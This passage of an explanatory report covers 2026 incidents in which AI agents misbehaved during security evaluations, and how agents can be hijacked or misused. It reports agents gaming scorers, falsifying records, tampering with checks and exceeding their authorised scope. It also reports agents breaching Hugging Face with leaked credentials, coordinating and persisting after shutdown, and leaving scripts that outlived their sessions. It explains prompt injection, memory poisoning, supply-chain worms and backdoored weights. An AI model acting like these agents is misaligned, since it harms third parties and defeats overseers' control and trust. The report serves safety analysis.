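Hundreds of agents joined projects to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the record of their own actions or tamper with the scorer, the software that marks the tasks. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would help the others learn how the scoring worked.

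The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. The agents targeted the site to find records of earlier attempts at such tests. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private files, including credentials for the company's production systems, which serve real users. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to join in. By that afternoon, about 700 were taking part, and one had run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

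OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 production "workers", the units of Hugging Face's servers that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. An agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live product.

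Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

### What the agents were after

The two reports give different motives for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution, so they would have had little reason to search for answers.

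METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the motives it found in their reasoning, often several for one agent. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

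The figures favour METR's reading, but they also show that most agents had both motives. The difference still matters for prevention. A company can keep answers out of reach of agents that look for them, but adding more checks gives agents more to deceive if they are trying to deceive whatever checks their work.

METR reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that they often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another also recognised this, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Early reports had suggested that the agents did not realise they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right that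 the agents did not intend to cause damage.

Moral doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agents could therefore apply ethical limits, and even enforce them on one another, while carrying out the attack. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

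The agents' help for one another is harder to classify, because it went beyond gaming their own scores. Nobody had asked them to help agents working on other tasks, and some gave up their remaining chance of a good score to do so. One left behind a script that would send the others information after its own session had ended, and called this "altruistic".

The agents most likely cooperated because training had taught them to, even where nobody wanted it. They were not pursuing a long-term ambition. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. Agents that thought they had already spoiled their own chances also had little to lose by helping. The reason for the cooperation made little practical difference to Hugging Face, but the cooperation itself mattered, because agents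 working alone could probably not have achieved as much.

METR's findings warrant some caution. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and cannot rule out that it was deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

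These problems cast more doubt on the details of the agents' motives than on the main events. OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own technical records of the breach, and the investigators read some of the agents' most incriminating reasoning directly.

### Breaches in other companies' tests

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have gained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of those runs. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, and it later disclosed a fourth.

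The cause was different from the one at OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test left them connected to the real internet. The models did not need to break out of a sandbox, and at first they could reasonably assume that everything they found was part of the exercise. Their behaviour once they had reason to doubt this is more revealing.

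In the four related runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued. Anthropic says that in two of them, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later in the same account, Anthropic uses this to explain every run in which a model knew the system was real and kept going. If the explanation applies to only two of the four runs, the other two look more like plain disregard for scope.

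In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to reach more of that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, and it never revisited that conclusion.

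The third model, which was unreleased, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the unreleased model best and Opus 4.7 worst. Mythos 5 is in between because it correctly identified the danger but then reasoned its way to rejecting that conclusion. An honest mistake about scope can do as much damage as a deliberate violation, but correcting the model's information would prevent only the mistake.

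The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for unauthorised behaviour in test runs with live internet access and found it in 10 of 122. In a separate, fully simulated study, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to combine these figures into a single rate of misbehavior, but they measure different things:

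| Test | What counts as a case | Cases | Where the actions took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | An agent joining the Hugging Face attack | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | Real systems |
| Anthropic's review | A run that breached a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs | Real systems |
| UK institute, live internet | A run with unsanctioned actions | 10 of 122 runs | Live internet |
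| UK institute, simulation | A run with an unrequested supply-chain attack | 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation |

The UK institute found ten cases, about one in every 12 runs, and Anthropic found six, about one in every 23,500. Combining them gives 16 cases in 141,128 runs, or about one in 8,800, which describes neither set of tests. Nearly all the runs are Anthropic's, so the combined rate depends almost entirely on its review.

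The two rates also count different behaviour under different conditions. Breaking into a real organisation is a much narrower category than taking an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, even if it had little reason to. An agent that finds its flag inside the sandbox never has to decide whether to attack something outside it, so a low rate may reflect how rarely agents had a reason to attack more than it reflects good conduct.

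Even within a single incident, the participation rate depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined. The first figure depends on how many agents ever found the board, while the second is closer to a measure of what an agent does when its peers are already breaking the rules. Most of the agents joined after one of them had found a way in and told the rest, so the breach is closer to one very large event than to 700 independent decisions.

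Comparisons within a single study are safer. The UK institute's simulation suggests that the newer of the two OpenAI models was over four times as likely to carry out the attack. Anthropic's incidents showed a more hopeful pattern, in which the newest model was the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. The UK result does not show that the newer model was more willing to cause harm, because a supply-chain attack also takes skill, and the older model might have tried just as often and failed.

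### Could agents keep unauthorised activity going?

Before the breach, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could operate without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the resulting Frontier Risk Report, which appeared in May.

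The study was about "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could do engineering work that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

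According to the report, agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Even with its unusual access, METR could have missed such a case, because an agent that hid its aims well would be the most likely to escape notice.

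The July breach fits METR's conclusions fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this was not a rogue deployment in the full sense, but the company did not know about the message board they were using to organise an attack. Their activity was also surprisingly persistent. Agents rebuilt a message board two days after OpenAI replaced the package store. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. No single agent had to plan for the long term, because later agents could find what earlier ones had left in shared systems.

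Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places in the store that agents had used for messages. Within a few days, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, though it found one more copy on 29 July. This supports METR's view that agents could not yet withstand a determined response. But the agents had enough time to break into another company before anyone responded.

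### Faulty tests or a trained disposition?

One interpretation is that these incidents resulted more from the tests than from the models. The companies told the models to attack things and removed some of their usual safeguards, and Anthropic left the network connected by mistake. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It later ran ExploitGym on models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In these preliminary experiments, the rate at which models attacked infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

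That is strong evidence that the setting matters. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If it had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. In the actual attack, a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. This calculation is only an illustration, since the agents influenced one another and a smaller group might never have started an attack.

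OpenAI had turned off filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A missing filter explains why nothing stopped an attack, but not why the agents attempted it. As far as METR could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says its models had also kept their safety training.

The rival interpretation is that training had taught the models to keep going by whatever means worked. OpenAI's own investigation is the best evidence for this. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, used that to change the time and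 was also rewarded.

OpenAI found that such probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. It also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This fits the earlier finding that a longer session gives an agent more chances to get around an obstacle. METR adds that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's training.

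OpenAI blames the models' alignment as well as the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to *OpenAI*, a CyberScoop news article about the technical report, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The two interpretations are compatible, and the evidence supports both for the Hugging Face breach. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to complete them, and training made them likely to take it. For Anthropic's incidents, the faulty setup explains more of what happened, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

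Better tests would prevent many repeats, but the problem would remain in ordinary work, because real jobs also include tasks that nobody can complete as instructed. A file may be missing, a password may have expired or a supplier's server may be down. The operator then needs the agent to stop and say so. Neither the two training examples nor the research contest in which OpenAI's model got around its sandbox involved cyberattacks.

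How much worse this could become depends partly on whether training can produce agents with lasting goals of their own. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that training favours short-term reward over long-term ambitions. In reinforcement learning, a plan that brings benefits only after the task has ended adds nothing to the model's score, and effort spent on it may lower the score. If he is right, training should produce many agents that cheat and few that scheme for power, and investigators have found this pattern so far.

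One reply is that training also produces habits it never directly rewarded. The agents that sacrificed their own attempts for others could not raise their scores by doing so, so pursuing reward on the task cannot fully explain their behaviour. Companies are also training models on longer tasks, which reward planning further ahead. A habit of planning over days could carry over to longer periods, just as the habit of cooperating carried over to the message board.

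The evidence so far favours Shah's view of agents' goals, but their behaviour is less reassuring, because short-term goals can require many of the same steps as long-term ones. In less than a week, agents that were mostly trying to pass a test gathered credentials, organised hundreds of helpers, falsified records and took control of another company's machines.

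## What happens when an outsider takes control of the system during its task?

An agent with no tendency to break rules can still do as much damage as the agents that attacked Hugging Face if an outsider controls what it reads, the software it runs, the passwords it uses or the model itself. The outsider then has whatever access the owner gave the agent. For an agent that repairs a company's software, that may include private code, cloud accounts and the power to send updates to customers. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists "confused deputy" attacks among the main threats to agents that use tools. In these attacks, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program with that permission to do it for them.

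### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

Prompt injection is the easiest way for an outsider to take control, because the attacker needs no password and no access to the agent. The attacker only needs to control some text that the agent will read, such as a web page, a log entry, a code comment or a support ticket, which many companies accept from anyone. The attack can work because a model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks where the owner's words end.

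The owner may see nothing unusual when the agent opens a ticket and later copies a file to an outside address, because the agent may have permission to do both. Anyone who reads the full session record can find the planted text, but the agent's final report may not mention it.

A long session gives the attacker more chances because the agent reads more. Suppose one outside page in 1,000 contains planted text, and the agent obeys such text 5% of the time. An agent that reads five pages then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of obeying an outsider, and an agent that reads 200 pages has about a 1 in 100 chance. These illustrative numbers assume an attacker who plants text widely and waits. A shorter session would not protect against an outsider who files the ticket the agent has to resolve, because the agent reads that ticket in the first minute.

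Planted text can also take effect long after the agent reads it. *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (Almalki and Masud, 2026) argues that malicious instructions can persist across many steps, and that filters on incoming text often miss attacks with a delayed effect. The paper reviews twenty others and contains no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. When the software around an agent replaces the conversation with a summary, the summary may keep an instruction but omit that it came from a stranger's web page. The instruction then looks to the agent like part of its task. Salle and colleagues found that summaries lose far more of the owner's prohibitions than of the steps to carry out, so a summary could keep a planted instruction and drop the rule against it.

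### Planted entries in stored memory

Many agents keep notes that they read in later sessions. An attacker who gets one false entry into those notes can influence every session that reads it. The attacker might add the entry through a prompt injection in an earlier session or by gaining access to the notes' storage.

The owner then has a harder job than with an ordinary injection, because the current session may contain no hostile page or ticket, only a note in the agent's own words that, for instance, a certain server is safe to send backups to. The evidence is in another session, perhaps weeks old. Controls often rest on the assumption that this cannot happen. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) find in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that most current controls are designed for AI systems that are short-lived, closely supervised or narrow in purpose.

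The longer a system works, the more notes it writes and reads. Splitting a job into short sessions does little to block this route of attack if the sessions all share the same notes. In a case that involved no outsider, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left.

### Poisoned packages and the worms of 2026

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as npm. An agent fixing a program routinely installs packages, and installing one can immediately run code on the machine. To exploit this, an attacker has to control the account or automated process that publishes a package, and the owner then sees what looks like an ordinary update.

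In May and June 2026, two worms (malicious programs that copy themselves) spread this way. The first, Mini Shai-Hulud, had begun in April with packages related to the software company SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). Its largest wave came in mid-May. On 11 May it reached TanStack, a set of free tools for building websites. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which took six minutes according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One of the affected packages normally has over 12 million downloads a week.

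The wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads, according to a review by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance (summarised in SC Media, 2026). The download figure seems to reflect the packages' popularity, so it is a poor guide to how many machines the worm infected.

The worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the worm stole a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories and that the company found no sign of access to user data or changes to its software. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI had been introducing settings that delay the installation of newly published packages. It says the updated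 settings would have stopped the download, but the two devices did not have them yet. The delay is especially useful for an agent that works for hours, since the agent might otherwise install a version that was published after its session began and that nobody has examined.

Mini Shai-Hulud also kept itself running through the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can make an assistant run a command whenever a session starts. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, a blog post by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, the worm's commands ran before the user had typed anything, with all of the agent's permissions and without asking for confirmation. The worm also changed the settings of other projects it found on the same machine, so deleting the original package did not remove it. An agent that moves between projects during a long job could restart the worm in each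 of them.

The second worm, Miasma, appeared on npm on 1 June. It infected more than 90 versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers had taken over the process that built and released Red Hat's packages, so the malicious versions carried genuine signatures. The worm stole passwords and keys for code repositories and the large cloud services, and used them to publish more poisoned packages. In some circumstances it could also delete a developer's personal files. A second wave followed two days later, with 286 malicious versions of 57 packages, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant*.

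In the third wave, the worm added itself directly to projects on GitHub, without needing a package. Opening an infected project in an AI coding assistant such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, or in some ordinary code editors, was enough to start the worm. The security company SafeDep published a list of 123 infected projects on 5 June, and its *Miasma Worm* reports that 86 were still infected six days later. Nearly all the cleaned projects belonged to organisations or developers with someone monitoring their security. Some owners had repaired only the main copy of their code and left the worm in other branches, the parallel copies where developers try out changes.

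Also on 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, in 105 seconds according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. The cause is disputed. Attackers had already poisoned a package from Microsoft's Durable Task project in May, and the security company StepSecurity found that the same contributor account was involved in both attacks (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenSourceMalware suspects that Microsoft had not fully cleaned up after the first attack. Microsoft has not confirmed this, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*, which quotes a company representative blaming an "internal management issue". A Microsoft spokesperson told The Hacker News that the company was investigating "potential malicious content".

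It is also unclear how many of the 73 repositories could have infected users of AI assistants. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* bases its headline on one group of researchers, and ComplexDiscovery warns that the public record did not establish the headline's claim. SafeDep's list does include the main Durable Task repository, which supports the claim only for that project.

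Most of the known victims were developers and the automated systems that build their software, and none of these reports describes a worm taking over an agent during a four-hour task. But an agent that installs a poisoned package or opens an infected project likewise exposes every credential it can access, however well the model behaves. In an earlier attack, in August 2025, malware in Nx, a tool for building software, used the AI assistants already installed on developers' machines to search for passwords and keys. According to SafeDep, the attack affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories.

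Further attacks are likely to take less work, because on 9 June someone published what they claimed was Miasma's complete code. It targets 15 AI coding agents, according to the security company Dataminr (2026).

### Credentials that still work

An attacker who has stolen an agent's credentials may be able to log in and make changes under the agent's name without using the agent itself. The owner would have to compare those logins and changes with the agent's own record to notice that the agent wasn't responsible for them.

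Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows how long such access can last. Grafana makes software for monitoring computer systems. On the evening of 11 May, Mini Shai-Hulud ran on its machines and stole credentials. The company replaced the credentials it thought were affected but missed one. Sixty hours after the theft, an extortionist used the missed credential to make a first change to Grafana's code, and later that day began copying all of the company's repositories. Grafana's security team did not learn of this until it received the ransom demand, 49 hours after the first change.

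Grafana refused to pay. It found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems, and the security firm Mandiant found no tampering in its public code or in the production code it delivers to users. Grafana had to reverse changes the attacker had made elsewhere. It also checked 1,200 repositories and has since moved towards credentials that expire quickly and give access only to what a job requires.

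A credential that expired within an hour would have been useless to an attacker who arrived sixty hours later, but long tasks make such limits harder to apply. An agent that works for six hours needs access for six hours, so its owner must either issue a long-lasting credential or set up a system that keeps renewing a short one. Many owners will issue the long-lasting credential because it is simpler.

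Even careful owners can overlook old credentials that still work. One developer replaced his GitHub access tokens in May and rebuilt both of his laptops from scratch, but in June the Miasma worm still got in with a token created in January. According to SafeDep, replacing individual tokens had not cancelled the broader authorisation behind them, so the old one kept working.

### Altered model weights

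An outsider who alters a model's weights before the owner deploys it controls the agent from its first action. This takes much more than a planted ticket. The attacker needs access to the systems where the developer trains or stores the model, or to the site from which the owner downloads it. (Poisoning the data used to train a new model can have similar effects, but that is a danger of training jobs.)

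The owner may notice nothing in testing, because the attacker can make the model behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular customer's name. The owner can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This shows whether someone swapped the file after publication, but not whether someone altered it before the developer took the fingerprint. Signature checks on Red Hat's packages had the same weakness, because the altered packages carried genuine signatures.

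Long sessions don't help an attacker alter the weights, but they make the agent more likely to encounter the trigger while it has access to something valuable. The published accounts of the two worms describe altered software and stolen credentials, not altered weights, so they don't show how common altered weights are.

### Will better-trained models end prompt injection?

Developers can train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and this may eventually solve the problem. A model that is better at resisting planted text protects every owner who uses it, without any effort on their part. There is also little sign of mass harm so far. In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its list of threats to applications built on language models, for the third year in a row. However, SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) notes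 that relatively few incidents have been recorded.

The number may be low because attacks rarely work, or because owners rarely notice them, since a successful injection can look like normal work. OWASP's list doesn't help decide between these explanations because it ranks threats by how dangerous its contributors consider them, not by how often they occur.

Better training can make each attack less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep trying, just as an agent can keep testing a barrier. If training cuts the success rate of each attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls from 63% to under 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Planting text on another thousand pages costs very little. Attempts may not be independent, however. A model that resists one version of an attack may resist a thousand similar ones, but an attacker who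 can see what failed may improve with each try.

A published attack success rate means little unless the source also states the model's name, the setting, the number of attempts and whether other defences were switched on. An attack can have a low success rate for single attempts in a short conversation and a high one over a day's work. Almalki and Masud criticise traditional security tests for looking at single steps and missing attacks that persist or spread.

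Training also does nothing to stop attacks that bypass the model. When Mini Shai-Hulud started from a settings file, it ran before the assistant's model had processed any input. A thief who uses an agent's password also never interacts with the model. Even perfect resistance to planted text would have done little to stop the worms of May and June. Better training makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an owner still has to limit what a successful attack can reach.

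### Telling a compromised agent from a misaligned one

A compromised agent and a misaligned one can look the same from outside. During Anthropic's test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 published a package and then broke into a security company. To the company, this would have looked much like an attack by Miasma, although no attacker had told the model to do it. According to SC Media's summary of the OWASP review, the model acted after finding setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent package.

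The name attached to an action is weak evidence. SafeDep examined 808 changes that introduced Miasma into people's projects, and all but three carried the name and email address of the project's real maintainer. Many also had false dates, some of them years old. An investigator has to find out what caused the behaviour:

| Evidence | Points to compromise | Points to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The record just before the behaviour began | The agent read outside text or ran altered software that called for the action | The agent met an obstacle, and the idea first appears in its own reasoning |
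| Service logs compared with the agent's record | The logs show actions the agent never took | The two match |
| Repeating the task without the suspicious material | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues |
| Repeating the task with a verified copy of the model | The behaviour stops, if someone had altered the weights | The behaviour continues |
| Who benefits | An outsider receives data, money or access | The agent finishes its task or gets a better score |

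The first row depends on knowing where each piece of text came from. In its review of cases from April to June 2026, OWASP recommends recording this. Without that record, an investigator who finds an instruction in an agent's notes may be unable to tell whether the owner, an outsider or the agent put it there.

Repeating the task is the strongest test, but it can mislead because agents do not behave identically every time. If a misaligned agent misbehaves in one session out of 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 repetitions will show nothing wrong. An investigator who removed a harmless web page before those repetitions might then wrongly conclude that the page had caused the misbehaviour. An agent could also recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

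The remedy depends on whether an outsider took control of the agent or the agent misbehaved on its own. After a compromise, the owner has to close the attacker's way in, replace every credential the agent could reach and check all other agents that read the same text or installed the same package. The owner can then resume using the same model. If the agent misbehaved on its own, replacing credentials does not help, because the model may misuse the new ones in the same way. The owner has to restrict or withdraw that model everywhere, including in sessions where nothing has gone wrong yet, and the developer has to change its training.

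Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined after reading messages from other agents. The messages worked like a prompt injection, except that no outsider wrote them. Blocking them was necessary but not enough. The agents soon rebuilt their message board, and OpenAI also had to shut down the models.

An owner who does not yet know the cause should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and stop other sessions that use the same model or read the same material. The owner should also save the agent's notes, settings and full record before cleaning up, because deleting a poisoned note or restoring an old settings file may destroy the only evidence of an outsider.

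## What does multi-hour autonomy give a malicious operator?

A malicious operator already has an agent that follows their instructions, so they don't need to hijack one, and no honest supervisor limits the agent's scope or reviews its work. An agent that can work for only a few minutes is some help, but a skilled person has to choose each next step. With multi-hour autonomy, the agent makes most of those choices itself.

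### Fewer people and more targets

Skilled attackers are scarce, which limits how many victims a group can handle at once. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, argues that agents reduce the time, skill and money needed for each stage of an attack. He expects criminals to buy services with agents built in, though he doesn't expect every petty criminal to become an expert. These services would make it worthwhile to attack companies that used to be too small.

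An early sign of this came in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a low-skilled attacker had used its model Claude to break into at least 17 organisations and extort them. According to Peters, who measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can sustain, Claude handled everything from collecting passwords to writing the ransom notes.

Agents also work through nights and weekends without tiring, but they do forget instructions. When an agent summarizes its earlier work, it can omit an attacker's order to avoid a closely watched machine as easily as it can omit an honest owner's prohibitions.

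The secrecy of using an agent instead of a human crew may matter more to an attacker than the agent's ability to work for hours. Members of a human crew can refuse to attack a hospital, quarrel over money or give evidence to the police. An agent can refuse too, but only while its safety training works. However, if the attacker rents the model from an AI company, the company may notice what the model is doing, as Anthropic did when it detected a large espionage campaign in September 2025.

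Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no provider sees what the operator does with it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in attack skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. It also cautions that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

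### Why 10,000 hours is not simply 2,500 tasks

By one rough estimate, a major state-level cyber operation takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled human work. The estimate draws on the SolarWinds breach of 2019 and 2020, in which a group linked to the Russian state hid malicious code in an update to widely used business software and reached several US government departments. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part, but their companies were among the victims, so they had a reason to exaggerate. If 200 people had worked 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, the total would be 64,000 hours. The 10,000-hour estimate is a cautious minimum, and both figures are largely guesswork.

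Ten thousand hours is the length of 2,500 four-hour tasks. If N agents work at once, each V times as fast as a person, the operation takes

10,000 / (N × V) hours.

A hundred agents working at five times human speed would finish 10,000 hours of human work in 20 hours. But this assumes the tasks are independent, every one succeeds and nobody is watching.

Some tasks must wait for others, since an attacker can't search a network before getting into it. Suppose 500 of the 2,500 tasks form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. At five times human speed each task takes 48 minutes, so the chain takes 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. Adding more agents would not shorten it.

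The chance of failure grows with each task in such a chain. At the 76% success rate estimated earlier for Claude Mythos Preview on four-hour tasks, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 6%. Three independent attempts at each task would raise it to 87%. But METR found that failures cluster on particular tasks, where trying again doesn't help. The agent also has to detect that an attempt has failed.

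Every attempt can also alert the victim. If each of the 2,500 tasks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation, the operation would have only an 8% chance of staying hidden to the end. Many of the tasks are preparation that never touches the victim's network. If only 500 tasks touch it, the chance of staying hidden rises to 61%. These figures are illustrative, but stealth matters more in longer operations because the risk of exposure accumulates.

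The 10,000-hour figure can also understate how dangerous agents are, because most victims are much easier to break into than a government department.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests for this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to take over. Its first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

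AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Five consecutive four-hour tasks would all succeed about 30% of the time if each had a 79% chance of success, and about 60% of the time if each had a 90% chance.

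Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, a difference of three or more would appear by chance about 37% of the time. There is stronger evidence of progress from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with operational technology. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

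These networks were easy targets because the agents started with access, nobody was defending the networks, many common security tools were missing, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The earlier ranges contained deliberate weaknesses for agents to find, but this one has no planted attack route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

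| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
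| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median running time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Comparing these two times doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to break in.

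The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. This behavior, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, is a sign of real progress in long, open-ended work. In late 2025 the security company Irregular had described long chains of steps as an effective barrier to AI attackers. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explained that models handled individual actions well but lost track of the overall plan and rarely recovered from dead ends. It also warned against relying on these weaknesses, which did not stop either Astra model a year later.

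Zero Energy still had no security team, only automatic protection on its machines. An error in the setup also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, though they had no passwords. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

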